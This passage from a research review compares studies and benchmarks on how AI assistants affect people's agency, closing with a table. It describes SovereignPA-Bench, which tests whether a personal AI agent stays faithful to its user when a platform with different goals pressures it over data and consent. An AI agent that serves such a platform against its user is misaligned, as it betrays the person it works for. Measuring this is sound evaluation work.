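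Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, cover a much wider field, with 809 measures of how AI models affect people's psychological, physical and social lives. They ran 48,540 conversations between ten models and simulated teenagers and adults. The models passed 68.7% of the tests for desired behaviour and 53.1% of the tests for avoiding harmful behaviour. In 83.3% of the cases that experts reviewed, most of the experts agreed with the automated judge. These totals combine agency with matters such as privacy and physical health, so they don't show an effect on personal influence. The agency measures cover only the assistant's behaviour over six turns of conversation, so they don't show what a real person can do afterwards either.

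*SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing influence by intervention. It tests whether a personal AI agent acts for its user when working through a platform with different goals. The benchmark changes one pressure at a time and keeps the rest fixed, so any difference in the agent's behaviour comes from that pressure. Across 17 open-weight models, the platform's requests for data and the user's own consent rules mattered more than how the platform ranked the options. The same design applied to the car would keep the passenger's request fixed and vary what the car's owner wants, to see whether the destination changes. However, the users are synthetic, and measuring whether an agent is faithful to a user's wishes doesn't show how many outcomes the user could have chosen from.

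### The studies against the two effects

Of the studies in the next table, only the grid experiment estimates anyone's influence in bits.

| Study | Evidence | Options | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 400 simulated layouts, compared with a random assistant | Not reported, but the simulated runs contain the variety of end cells | Measured for a bystander |
| *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* | 18 programmers and a simulated one | Not measured | Indirect signs: suggestions accepted and text deleted |
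| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million conversations | Not measured | Signs of loss, with no way to record a gain |
| Shao and colleagues | 249,834 conversations | Not measured | Who leads, and whether people rework the output |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | 3,000 tests of 25 models | Not measured | Assistant behaviour expected to support it |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | 48,540 simulated conversations | Not measured | Assistant behaviour, combined with other effects on people |
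| *SovereignPA-Bench* | Synthetic users and 17 models | The ranking of options, not their number | Whether the agent stays faithful under pressure |
| Adoption figures | Number of users or amount of work done | Not measured | Not measured |
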